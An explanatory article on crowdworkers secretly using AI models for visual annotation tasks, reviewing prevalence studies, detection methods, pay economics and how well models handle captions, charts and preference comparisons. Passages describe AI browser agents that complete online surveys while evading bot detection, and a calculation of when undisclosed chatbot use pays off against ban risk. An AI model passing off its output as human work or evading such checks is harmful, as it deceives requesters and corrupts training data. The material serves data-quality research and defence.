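# Crowdworkers secretly using AI models to complete visual annotation tasks

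## What visual annotation is and what counts as secret AI use

Visual annotation is paid work in which people describe, label or judge images, charts and videos, mostly so that AI developers can use the results to train or test models. In one such job, a company sends an annotator a photograph of a traffic light with a road sign beside it, along with two AI models' answers to the question of how many directions a waiting car could take when the light turns green. The first answer gives three directions and names the arrows on the sign, and the second gives two. The annotator must choose the answer that describes the photograph correctly. The annotator pastes the photograph and both answers into a chatbot instead of looking, reads in its reply that the first answer is better, and clicks on it. The company then records the chatbot's choice as a human judgement.

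The job in this example is real, but the pasting is invented. The photograph and answers come from *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test set that researchers at Meta built to measure how well AI models judge other models' answers about images. Their annotators answered three questions about each pair of answers: whether the first was correct, whether the second was correct, and which was better, with "about equal" as an option. A vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text, can attempt all three.

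### The tasks

Requesters, the researchers and companies that commission and pay for labels, buy several kinds of visual work.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Caption | The annotator writes "A brown dog sleeps on a red sofa next to an open laptop." |
| Answer to a question about an image or chart | A bar chart shows exports by year; the annotator types the year in which they fell. |
| Boxes and points | The annotator draws a rectangle around every pedestrian in a street scene, or clicks once on each apple in a bowl. |
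| Marking false statements | A model's description mentions an umbrella; the photograph has none, and the annotator highlights the phrase. |
| Preference comparison | The annotator picks the better of two model answers about the same photograph. |
| Video description | The annotator writes down, in order, what a person in a short clip takes out of a drawer and where they put it. |

The standard captioning task dates from 2013. The annotator gets one picture, a text box and a short list of rules, such as writing at least eight words and not guessing what the people in the picture are thinking. *I Hope This Is Helpful* (Simons, Gurari and Fleischmann, 2020) used a version of this task to collect five captions for each of 39,213 photographs that blind people had taken with a phone app. The 1,623 workers spent about 3,736 hours in total and earned 55 cents per batch of five pictures, or roughly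 $8.41 an hour at the median pace.

Preference comparisons now often involve more than choosing between two answers. For *You Only Judge Once* (2026), annotators ranked eight model answers about the same image from best to worst. *Omni-Reward* (2025) instructs annotators to specify how one response beats the other, on tasks that include video understanding. Some video work involves no writing. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a freelance journalist who reviews AI-generated videos for Meta, checking for visual artifacts and surreal-looking errors.

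### Who does the work

Some requesters recruit on open platforms, where people sign up and choose among small tasks. Amazon's Mechanical Turk was the largest of these for much of its life. It paid people a few cents at a time, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Amazon closed it on 30 September 2026, after 21 years. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), the closure also removed its workers from SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's tool for running labelling jobs. Older evidence about Mechanical Turk annotators therefore describes a workforce that requesters can no longer hire there. Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research studies and AI data work, is still open.

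Other requesters go to a data company, which finds contractors, gives them the client's guidelines and delivers the labels. Surge AI did this for Yasunaga and colleagues, who offered $250 an hour and needed specialists in 30 academic subjects as well as mathematicians and generalists. Data work can also pay far less. Yang (2026) interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia for *An AI job boom?*. Most did general tasks, such as drawing boxes on images for drones and self-driving cars, and normally earned as little as A$6 a day. Workers with doctorates or similar qualifications could get A$400–800 an hour for specialised tasks, but these rarely came up.

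Data companies also separate the people who label images from the organisations that use the labels. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, reports on an investigation by the Dutch nonprofit SOMO, which found at least 30 data-work firms, including Scale AI, Appen, Toloka and Sama, that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Workers often sign non-disclosure agreements and very commonly do not know who the client is. The client may learn about AI use only if the data company checks for it and reports it.

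### How several labels become one

Anyone can misread a picture, so requesters usually buy more than one label per item and take a majority vote when the answer is a choice. Yasunaga and colleagues had three annotators judge each item and kept the majority's verdict on whether an answer was correct. For judgments of which answer was better, they discarded items if all three annotators gave different replies or if the majority called the answers equal.

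Suppose three annotators decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases and exactly two are wrong in 2.7%, so the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Their mistakes are no longer independent if they consult models that share errors.

Voting is a poor way to choose a caption, since five people can describe a photograph in five acceptable ways. Simons and colleagues kept all five captions for each photograph.

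Requesters also commonly treat inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label to the same item, as a sign of quality. In pilot rounds, Yasunaga and colleagues found that some annotators marked answers down over details the image could not settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. They then told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, and the share of correctness judgements on which all three annotators agreed rose from 61% to 75%.

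### What preference comparisons are for

Developers use many preference comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and gives the answer a score. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book, an online course on training models from human feedback, sets out the usual method, a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

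P(an annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. The developer then trains another model to write answers that score highly, so the annotators' clicks shape answers that no annotator reads. Each click carries little information. According to the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives on the screen, and it may still describe the picture wrongly.

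A developer can also get these judgements openly from a model, a practice known as AI feedback, and pay much less. The available price comparison is limited evidence, as it comes from *The Economics of Alignment*, a personal blog by jmamath that draws on a 2024 paper. It puts a human comparison at up to $0.67, or up to $670,000 for a million, and AI feedback at about one eleventh of the human price. The RLHF Book says that nobody outside the developers knows how much of the latest models' preference data comes from people and how much from AI.

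People still catch some flaws that models miss, which is one reason to keep paying them. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of the same AI-generated images by people and by a VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On whether an image matched its prompt, the VLM's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.70, slightly higher than the correlation between human raters (0.67). On visual flaws such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts, the VLM's correlation with people was 0.59, lower than the 0.64 between human raters, and the VLM was more lenient. The case for human raters was therefore weak for prompt-matching and stronger for flaws, though models newer than this one from 2025 may have closed the gap.

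A requester who wanted a model's judgement could buy it directly. As one respondent said in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers about AI use in crowdsourced text studies, "the researcher can just use the LLM directly." When an annotator secretly uses a model, the requester pays the price of human work without knowing which model the annotator used or what they asked it.

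### From polishing a sentence to leaving the room

Undisclosed AI use means producing all or part of a label with an AI model without telling the requester, who expects human work. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuum from help with wording or translation to handing an entire study over to AI, with no clear cut-offs in between. The paper is about online behavioural experiments, but the continuum also applies fairly well to visual annotation.

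In the mildest cases, the annotator looks at the traffic light, decides how to label it, and asks a chatbot only to tidy the sentence explaining the decision, so the judgement is still the annotator's. The same habit does more damage in a captioning task, because the wording of the caption is the label.

An annotator may also choose an answer first and then ask a chatbot to check it. The answer changes only if the chatbot disagrees and the annotator defers to it. The submitted answer is then the model's, often on the difficult items for which the requester most wanted a person's judgment.

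Further along, the annotator takes the model's answer, as in the opening example. Dias found something close to this among Brazilian workers who classified posts and ads for Meta through Appen, although their task was fact-checking rather than image labelling. They earned about ten cents a post and had to classify 40 posts an hour. Under that pressure, and without adequate guidelines, they often turned to ChatGPT.

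In the most extreme case, the annotator leaves the job to a browser agent, an AI system that operates a web page by reading the screen, clicking and typing. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), researchers ran nine such agents through an entire online survey, with instructions to work without human help. A year ago, pasting was probably more common than using agents. In *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research*, Denison (2025) wrote that participants using ChatGPT for open-ended questions were a far more common threat than agents, though this is Prolific's account of its own platform. Researchers have since measured AI use among annotators in several ways, mainly on text tasks.

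People can gradually move along this range. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, retelling interviews from New Scientist, quotes a worker under the name Carol who began by having AI check her work against the project's guidelines. She was terrified of losing her income, and after that it became easier to run everything through a model.

Rules for annotators tend to forbid the whole range of AI use. Prolific's *Can I use AI assistance tools in my submission?* tells participants not to use AI tools unless a researcher explicitly asks for one. The annotators who compared text answers for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) were not allowed to use language-model tools either. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained an internal document for contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects. It bars even the writing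 aid Grammarly and AI translation. Mercor, a data company that employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects.

Researchers disagree about when AI use is acceptable in crowdsourcing. Some respondents in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* ruled it out altogether, while a smaller group would allow it as an aid for people with language difficulties such as dyslexia. An annotator who has read no rule may honestly think that using AI to fix grammar is fine.

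### Random clicking, old bots and declared assistance

Bad labels can also come from annotators who don't use AI. One contractor told Cox about choosing at random without paying attention to the results, or deliberately picking the worst output to sabotage the training. The remedy may differ in these cases, since random choices tend to conflict with other annotators' labels, while a chatbot's answer usually looks sensible.

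Scripted bots are an older problem. Denison says they tend to give the same response throughout a survey, finish faster than a person could and fail basic tests meant to tell people from programs. Simple scripts like these fill in a form without interpreting the photograph, whereas a browser agent that uses a VLM can do both.

Declared model assistance is different because the requester supplies or permits the model's suggestions and keeps a record of them. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues built it into their rating task. Before an annotator opened an AI-generated image, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the instruction for that image and any reference pictures to list the objects that should appear, and a separate tool divided the image into regions. The annotator gave the image four scores and ticked boxes for objects that were missing or distorted and for regions with visible flaws. If a fault was not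 listed, the annotator could switch to a manual mode and type a description or draw a box. Anyone who gave less than full marks had to tick a fault or explain the deduction.

The 22 annotators were mostly graduate students, not crowdworkers, and three rated each image independently. A ready-made list of faults can still steer people towards those faults and away from others. But anyone who uses the data can read which model made the list and what information it was given, and can take that into account.

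The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes heavier assistance, in which existing reward models ranked candidate answers as initial guidance for annotators. The annotators then compared the answers to train a reward model for images and text. An annotator who accepted every suggested ranking would deliver the same labels as one who had secretly copied them. But the requester chose the models that made the suggestions and, if it saved those suggestions, can count how often annotators overruled them.

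## Estimating how many annotators use AI

### An experiment on captions

The only published count of AI use in visual annotation seems to come from a study of another question. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested whether people work differently when they expect an AI to grade them. In November 2024, they recruited 208 people in the United States through Prolific and asked each to caption 20 photographs of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. Each caption had to be 150 to 400 characters long, much longer than the standard captioning task requires.

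Participants received $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. On average, they earned $14 in 75 minutes. The researchers told 103 of them that a graduate student would do the grading and the other 105 that ChatGPT would, and neither group knew about the other. The instructions did not forbid AI. The web page allowed pasting because the researchers worried that blocking it would give people the idea of gaming the task. The experiment therefore measures how often people seek help when nobody has told them not to, and the rate could be lower under a clear ban.

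The page recorded whether a participant pasted any characters while writing a caption. Pasted text appeared in 10.4% of captions by people who expected a human grader and 20.1% of captions by people who expected ChatGPT to grade them, a relative difference of 93%.

A small group did most of the pasting. Twenty-six participants, one in eight, pasted text in at least 18 of their 20 rounds. Together they produced at least 468 of the experiment's roughly 640 captions with pasted text, or about three quarters.

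Pasted text is imperfect evidence that an AI wrote a caption, because a careful annotator may draft in a word processor and paste the result. It is probably better evidence here than in most writing tasks, though, because an annotator describing a photograph has no source text to copy. Counting pasted captions also misses anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer or reads it off a phone.

At the end of the study, Almog and colleagues asked the 208 participants whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, and assured them that the answer would not affect their pay. Thirteen said yes. The researchers then offered participants $1 for correctly guessing whether Originality.ai, a program for detecting AI-written text, would flag any of their captions. Twenty-nine guessed that it would, including 13 of the 26 who had pasted text in nearly every round and 13 people who had never pasted anything.

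An honest writer who distrusts AI detectors may also answer yes to the paid question, because it requires a prediction about a detector. Some of the admitted AI help was minor. One participant had asked ChatGPT only about the purpose of a white umbrella in a picture of a woman photographing a cupcake.

Counting only the 13 unpaid admissions gives 6% of participants. Counting everyone who either pasted in at least 18 rounds or expected the detector to flag them gives 42 people, or 20%. This range is rough because neither figure includes people who pasted occasionally and denied using AI.

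The choice of grader also affected the captions themselves. People who expected ChatGPT to grade their work wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) in less time (85 seconds, against 94). Both the human graders and ChatGPT gave these captions lower marks than others of the same length. The extra pasting does not explain the lower marks, since the human graders preferred captions with pasted text.

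Requesters have a strong financial reason to use a model for grading. Model grading cost the researchers $11.67, while three graduate students charged $6,480 for the same work. If the effect holds outside this experiment, requesters who tell annotators that a model is grading them will also get more AI-written captions.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for answering questions about images or charts, drawing boxes and points, marking false statements, making preference comparisons, or annotating video. Logging pastes would reveal little about most of these tasks, because they end in a click or a short answer. There is no rate for data companies' contractors either. The dismissals that Cox reported show that some of them secretly use AI, but a handful of cases isn't enough to estimate how common this is. For everything except captions, the evidence has to come from text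 tasks and surveys.

### Summaries on Mechanical Turk

The first well-known estimate appeared in June 2023, in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They chose the task partly because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot. Forty-four workers produced 46 usable summaries.

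The researchers then had to decide which summaries a model had written. A ready-made detector, GPTZero, recognised only six of ten summaries that they had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier to distinguish human from AI writing. They used the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from a 2019 study that used the same abstracts as human examples. They generated 320 AI examples by giving ChatGPT the task's instructions. The classifier sorted 99% of the test summaries correctly, and 97% when the test used abstracts that it had not seen in training.

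The classifier gave each new summary a probability that ChatGPT had written it. Of the 46 summaries, 21 (46%) had a probability above 50%, and 15 (33%) had one above 98%. The often-quoted range of 33–46% therefore comes from using two different thresholds. The uncertainty from the small sample is wider, with 95% confidence intervals of 31–61% for the 50% threshold and 20–45% for the 98% threshold.

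Keystroke records offered a partial check on the classifier. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, but often this was phrases from the abstract itself, so pasting alone was weak evidence of AI use. At the strict threshold, the classifier labelled all five summaries without pasting as human. In 13 of the pasted summaries, less than 10% of the text matched the abstract word for word, so the workers had evidently pasted from somewhere else. The classifier attributed ten of these 13 to ChatGPT.

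The finding was a useful early warning, but it is weak evidence about visual labels today because the sample was tiny, the task suited chatbots, and Mechanical Turk has since closed. The problem also occurred on Prolific, where a follow-up a month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that roughly 30% of participants used a model on the same kind of task.

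### The dispute over AI agents

By late 2025 researchers had begun to worry that AI agents were completing online surveys. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an agent that evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. His test showed that such agents could work, but didn't measure how many people were using them.

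*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common AI agents are among online survey respondents. Gordon works for Prolific, which paid for the audit and built the detection tool. In the first version, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 suppliers and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. A revised abstract describes the same design as 13 samples from 10 platforms, and gives rates of 11–16% for Mechanical Turk and at most 1% for every other platform.

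Before the audit, the team tested the tool on 125 surveys completed by AI systems (25 each by ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Prolific's own agent) and 124 completed by people, and it made no mistakes. But 124 people are too few for a precise estimate of the false positive rate, the share of honest participants wrongly flagged. With no errors in 124 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.4% at the 95% confidence level. If the tool flags less than 1% of participants, those few might therefore be AI agents or false alarms.

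Westwood, who had declined an invitation to work on the audit, told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome. He added that nobody could verify the claims because the company had not given outside researchers access to its tool. Two of the audit's authors are Prolific employees and a third used to advise the company. The others are academics who said Prolific did not pay them for the work.

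In response to the wider alarm, Gordon argues that the flagged responses did not look like the work of modern AI. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the chatbots that the team ran through the same survey beat people on nearly every measure. Gordon concluded that old scripted bots had produced most of the flagged responses. This is plausible for the responses that the tool caught, but it does not account for any AI agents that the tool missed, since their answers would look like those of unusually good participants.

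Each side accuses the other of secrecy. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), a letter that Gordon co-signed and *PNAS* rejected, complains that Westwood withheld his agent's code, so nobody could test his central claim. It also argues that building an agent that can finish one survey is much easier than building one that can keep up a credible account on a platform for months. This seems right, although it applies less to someone who personally passes the identity check and then leaves the work to an agent.

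*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, another audit, found much higher rates. Failure rates on its AI tests ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% among people tested in person. Inattention could explain part of the gap, because participants may answer less carefully at home than in front of a researcher. Even so, the abstract states, as Gordon and colleagues do, that some platforms currently have few agents.

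Other suspected cases have turned out to be inconclusive. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* revisits its team's earlier suggestion, based on patterns in response times, that bots had entered one of the team's Prolific datasets. It accepts a critic's demonstration that those patterns were not enough to establish this. This matters for tasks that ask workers to draw boxes or click on images, because response times are among the few traces that such tasks leave.

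Fully autonomous agents were probably rare on the better platforms when Gordon and colleagues audited them. Prolific's chief executive, in Bradley's *AI agent debate*, calls the threat on these platforms "more hypothetical than empirical", but says the finding does not make him comfortable. The audit's tool is designed to detect agents, not people who copy a chatbot's answers. Gordon and colleagues also saw signs that people were using models to help them answer, particularly on open-ended or difficult questions.

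### Matching chat histories to submitted work

The most direct evidence on crowdworkers' use of AI comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026). The paper draws on the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, along with records of every study they had taken part in. These records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, about 1,750 per worker.

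For each submission, the researchers checked whether the worker had sent ChatGPT a message between starting and finishing. They found 12,564 such submissions. They then used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify the conversations by whether ChatGPT had supplied material for an answer or the worker had been chatting about something else. The lead author labelled 100 of the submissions by hand, and 88 of those labels matched the model's.

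ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 submissions, or 1.0%. Although 68% of the workers had used it for this purpose at least once, most did so rarely, and only 13.5% of workers had its help on 2% or more of their submissions. 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases, an even stronger concentration than in the captioning experiment.

Surveys give very different estimates. Sehgal and colleagues also asked 504 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11% said yes. Another 1,996 workers reported only how many statements in a list were true of them, which hid their individual answers. Comparing lists with and without the statement about AI gave an estimate of 14%, which was not statistically significantly different from 11%.

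About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had used it on a study at some point, as the chat histories suggest, the true share would be above 40%. Some workers may have forgotten a single use among hundreds of studies, and those who shared their histories were experienced and had many chances to use it. Still, the gap suggests that requesters will seriously underestimate AI use if they rely on asking annotators. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, nine of 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of a survey about this problem.

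The 1% figure could be too low, because three quarters of the 408 workers also used another AI service more than once a month and the researchers could not see those conversations. It could also be too high, because weekly ChatGPT users probably get more help from it than other workers do. There is no separate figure for tasks with images. The data suggest that multiple-choice questions do not prevent AI use, since about 53% of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the form that most visual labels take.

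### Why the figures differ so widely

| Source | Platform and date | Task | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summaries of medical abstracts | A classifier attributed the text to ChatGPT | 33–46% of summaries |
| Almog and colleagues | Prolific, November 2024 | Captions for photographs | The participant pasted text | 10.4% of captions with a human grader, 20.1% with ChatGPT |
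| Gordon and colleagues | Ten platforms, published 2026 | A survey | An automatic check detected an agent | 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk, at most 1% elsewhere |
| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Seven platforms | Surveys | The participant failed tests for agents | 6–41% of participants |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | Studies of many kinds | ChatGPT supplied material for an answer | 1.0% of submissions |

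Much of the spread in these estimates comes from counting different things. The share of people who have ever used AI on a task is far higher than the share of tasks on which they used it. In the same chat histories, the two figures were 68% and 1%. For a requester, the share of labels made with AI matters most.

Estimates also depend on which kind of AI use a study measures. Gordon and colleagues looked for programs working alone, while Sehgal and colleagues looked for people getting help from one particular chatbot. The first could be rare even if the second is common. Rothschild and colleagues make this distinction and accuse Westwood of blurring it.

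AI use varies widely by task, even on one platform. Prolific's average over more than three years was 1%, but pasting affected 10–20% of captions, and about 30% of participants used a model to write summaries. People have more to gain from a chatbot on long writing tasks. In the chat histories, workers were more likely to get help on studies that took longer or paid better. Lin's (2026) review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, likewise puts text-heavy tasks at the highest risk and supervised or identity-checked settings at lower risk.

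Rates also differ between platforms when the task is identical. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. A rate measured on Mechanical Turk mostly describes that platform, not crowdworkers in general.

The effect of time is harder to judge. Sehgal and colleagues found no detectable increase in AI use up to February 2026, but visual tasks may be an exception. ChatGPT had only recently gained the ability to interpret images when the captioning experiment took place, and models have since become much better at it. Annotators now have more reason to paste in a photograph than they did in 2024, but no measurement shows whether more of them do.

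### What a requester can reasonably assume

It is reasonable to start by assuming that annotators had outside help with 10–20% of long captions collected on an open platform, if the project neither forbids AI nor prevents its use. This range is based on a single experiment from 2024 and uses pasting as a sign of help, so the true figure for a new project could easily fall outside it. Short captions are probably less affected, since there is less work to save.

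The 1% from the chat histories is the best available estimate for quick judgements about images on a platform that checks identities. It is an average over all sorts of studies, most of them probably unlike annotation, and the rate for a long or difficult labelling job could be much higher. No existing figure is suitable for preference comparisons by a data company's contractors. Contractors often work for longer and for more money than people who take surveys. Both were associated with more AI use on Prolific, but nobody has tested whether the same is true among contractors.

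An average can also be a poor guide to a particular batch. Since a few people account for most of the AI use, one batch may contain almost none and the next a great deal. People who paste text also work faster. In the captioning experiment, captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long as those with it. If 20 annotators work the same hours and one of them pastes every caption, working three times as fast as the others, that annotator is 5% of the workforce but delivers 3 of every 22 captions, or about 14%.

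High approval rates are not evidence that few annotators use AI. Requesters approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified, about the same rate as for unassisted ones. The researchers could confirm that the instructions had prohibited AI in 60 of these cases, and the requester paid for all 60.

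## Judging which visual tasks annotators can hand to a model

### What the annotator weighs

An annotator tempted to use a model has to consider how much time it would save, whether the requester would pay for the result, and the chance of getting caught. A requester can estimate all three before commissioning a task, such as typing a long caption.

An annotator paid $1.50 for each 200-word caption might spend 45 seconds looking at the photograph, five minutes typing at 40 words a minute and 15 seconds rereading. At six minutes per caption, that is $15 an hour. With a chatbot, the annotator might need only 90 seconds to take a screenshot, paste in a saved prompt, wait, skim the reply and copy it into the form, which raises the rate to $60 an hour. These times are assumptions, but captions with pasted text were also much quicker to produce in Almog and colleagues' experiment, which used shorter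 captions.

In this example, the annotator earns more by using the chatbot as long as the requester accepts more than a quarter of its captions, so the captions don't have to be very good.

Some requesters are much more selective. For a crowdsourced task in *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), annotators had to choose from a list the associations present in an image. To qualify, they had to answer at least 18 of 21 exam questions correctly, and only 1,138 of the 5,297 people who finished the exam passed. An exam like this keeps out people who copy a weak model's answers, but it also gives people who would fail on their own a reason to consult a strong model.

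How much risk of a ban is worth taking depends on what the annotator would lose. Each chatbot caption in the example saves four and a half minutes, worth about $1.13 at the rate for typing by hand. If a ban would cost four weeks of work at 29 hours a week, or $1,740, using the chatbot pays only if the chance of a ban is below about 1 in 1,550 per caption. If the project is about to end and a ban would cost six hours of work, or $90, using the chatbot pays if that chance is below 1 in 80.

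For an annotator with no other income, a higher fee changes neither threshold, because it raises the value of the saved time and the lost work equally. A higher fee deters more when it lifts pay above what the annotator could earn elsewhere. Annotators can also limit their losses by spreading the work over several accounts. *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026), a blog post, quotes a 2023 article by Josh Dzieza about a Kenyan annotator who did this after a suspension. The annotator used ChatGPT to finish $10 tasks in minutes and said he got high marks for quality.

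How often annotators get caught is unclear. One contractor told Cox that AI use was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Reviewers on those projects look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Only speed applies as a clue to clicks and boxes, which contain no prose.

This comparison helps show which tasks are most exposed to cheating, though few people would calculate it explicitly and many would not cheat however much they stood to gain.

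### How much handwork each task leaves

| Task | What the annotator gives the model | What comes back | Handwork left | Likely time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | A screenshot and a saved prompt | Finished text | One paste | Large if the caption is long |
| Question about an image or chart | A screenshot that includes the question | A word, a number or a choice | A click or a few keystrokes | Small, except on difficult charts |
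| Preference comparison | A screenshot or copy of the image and both answers | A choice, with reasons if needed | A click, sometimes a paste | Larger when the answers are long |
| Marking false statements | The image and its description | A list of doubtful phrases | Finding and highlighting each phrase | Moderate |
| Points, boxes and outlines | A screenshot | Coordinates or a location in words | All the clicking and drawing | None, or a loss |
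| Video description | A video file, a screen recording or a series of stills | Finished text | Getting the clip out of the page, then one paste | Large if the clip is long |

The last column is an estimate based on the steps involved, as nobody seems to have timed annotators doing this for each kind of task. For quick tasks, using a chatbot may take as long as doing the work. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues reported that their annotators needed 30–90 seconds to rate an AI-generated image when they were openly given a model's suggestions. Taking a screenshot and reading a reply could easily use up most of that time.

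A browser agent also does the clicking, so an annotator can save time even on quick tasks, provided the model's answers are good enough.

### Captions

In an early comparison, a model described some things as usefully as crowdworkers did. In *From Crowdsourcing to Large Multimodal Models* (2024), He, Jain and colleagues collected descriptions of 504 images of computer-generated characters from 136 Mechanical Turk workers, and had GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, describe the same characters. They then trained a classifier to identify each character's features from the descriptions alone, and scored the classifier from 0 to 1.

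The classifier scored about the same on shirts with the workers' descriptions (0.77) as with GPT-4V's (0.78), and higher on shoes with GPT-4V's (0.42 against 0.27). It scored higher with the workers' descriptions on height (0.41 against 0.34) and hair colour (0.29 against 0.23). Many of these scores are low, and the characters came from a game engine, so the results are only a rough guide to captions of real photographs.

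Later models make mistakes in few of their sentences. For *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), people checked about 104,000 sentences from captions by several VLMs. GPT-5 made a false statement in 6.5% of its sentences, compared with 26.6% for ShareGPT, an older captioning model.

A small per-sentence error rate adds up over a long caption. The sentences averaged about 18 words, so a 200-word caption has around 11. If GPT-5's errors were independent, about half of such captions would contain at least one false statement. The errors were often subtle, such as a wrong colour or texture, and a requester who only skims would probably pay for most of the captions.

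Long typed captions are therefore the common image task that annotators can most easily hand to a model. Asking annotators to speak their captions makes this harder, since they can't simply paste the model's reply.

### Questions about images and charts

By 2024, a small, free model could answer simple yes-or-no questions about photographs. Lu and Zhong (2024), in *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators*, asked LLaVA-NeXT 40 such questions about each of 1,000 celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset. Its answers matched the original human labels 79.5% of the time. Running the model cost about $4 for all 40,000 labels, while commercial labelling services quoted $530 to $2,420.

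Agreement between the model and the original labels varied widely by question. It was 97% on whether the person wore eyeglasses, 59% on whether they were attractive and 23% on whether they had pale skin. Two reviewers rechecked every disagreement. On skin, they sided with the model 406 times and with the original labels 368 times, which suggests that the question was poorly defined. On eyeglasses, they sided with the original labels in 28 of 30 cases, so those disagreements were mostly the model's mistakes.

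Charts were harder for models at the time. According to *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026), GPT-4o scored 47.1 in 2024 on reasoning questions about charts from scientific papers, while people scored 80.5.

Even much newer models struggle with specialist charts. In *Chartography* (2026), the best model setup passed 45.0% of trials on 100 expert-written tasks about charts used in professional work, such as engineering design charts. Most failures came from misreading the graphic or lacking knowledge of the field's conventions. But the researchers had screened the tasks to make sure they were difficult for leading models, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary charts. A current model would probably have no trouble finding the year exports fell on a plain bar chart.

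Annotators are therefore more tempted to use a chatbot on difficult charts, where its answers are less reliable, than on easy ones, where it saves them little time.

### Preference comparisons

In early 2025, Yasunaga and colleagues found that the best VLMs chose the better of two answers 72% of the time on their test, where guessing would give 50%. The results depended heavily on the material. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the two top models, scored 87% on questions about images but 64% on general correctness, according to a breakdown in *Omni-Reward*. *Omni-Reward*'s own model, trained to judge answers, reached 76.3% on a similar test.

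*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports more recent figures for a related task, choosing between AI-generated or edited images. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human preferences 75–77% of the time on three tests and 61% on a fourth. GPT-5 was a few points lower on each.

Requesters may still pay for work with these scores, because people also disagree with each other, as Yasunaga and colleagues' annotators often did. If an annotator differs from the majority on a quarter of the items, the requester can't conclude from this that a model made the choices.

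Annotators save more time by using a model when there is more to read. Comparing two one-line answers takes seconds, but some projects ask annotators to rank eight long answers or explain their choice in writing. Those comparisons are nearly as tempting to hand over as captions.

### False statements in captions

Models are worse at finding mistakes in captions than you might expect from how well they write them. Saito and colleagues showed VLMs one sentence at a time with its image and asked the models to rate from 0 to 100 how well the two matched. They then measured how often a true sentence scored higher than a false one; chance would give 50%. Gemini-3-Pro did best, averaging 79.8%, followed by GPT-5 at 77.9%.

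The averages overstate how well the models spot mistakes, because they include captions from weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to spot. Gemini-3-Pro scored only 54.2% on captions it had written itself. GPT-5 scored 60.4% on the same captions, and no model exceeded 62.2%. This is partly because models tend to approve their own mistakes, but the strongest captioners' errors were also subtle. The models had particular trouble catching errors in counts and in which way something was facing.

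Highlighting the exact phrase that is wrong is even harder. When the researchers told four models that a sentence contained an error and asked where it was, the best model found about 24% of the false phrases. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro were not among the four, so stronger models may do better.

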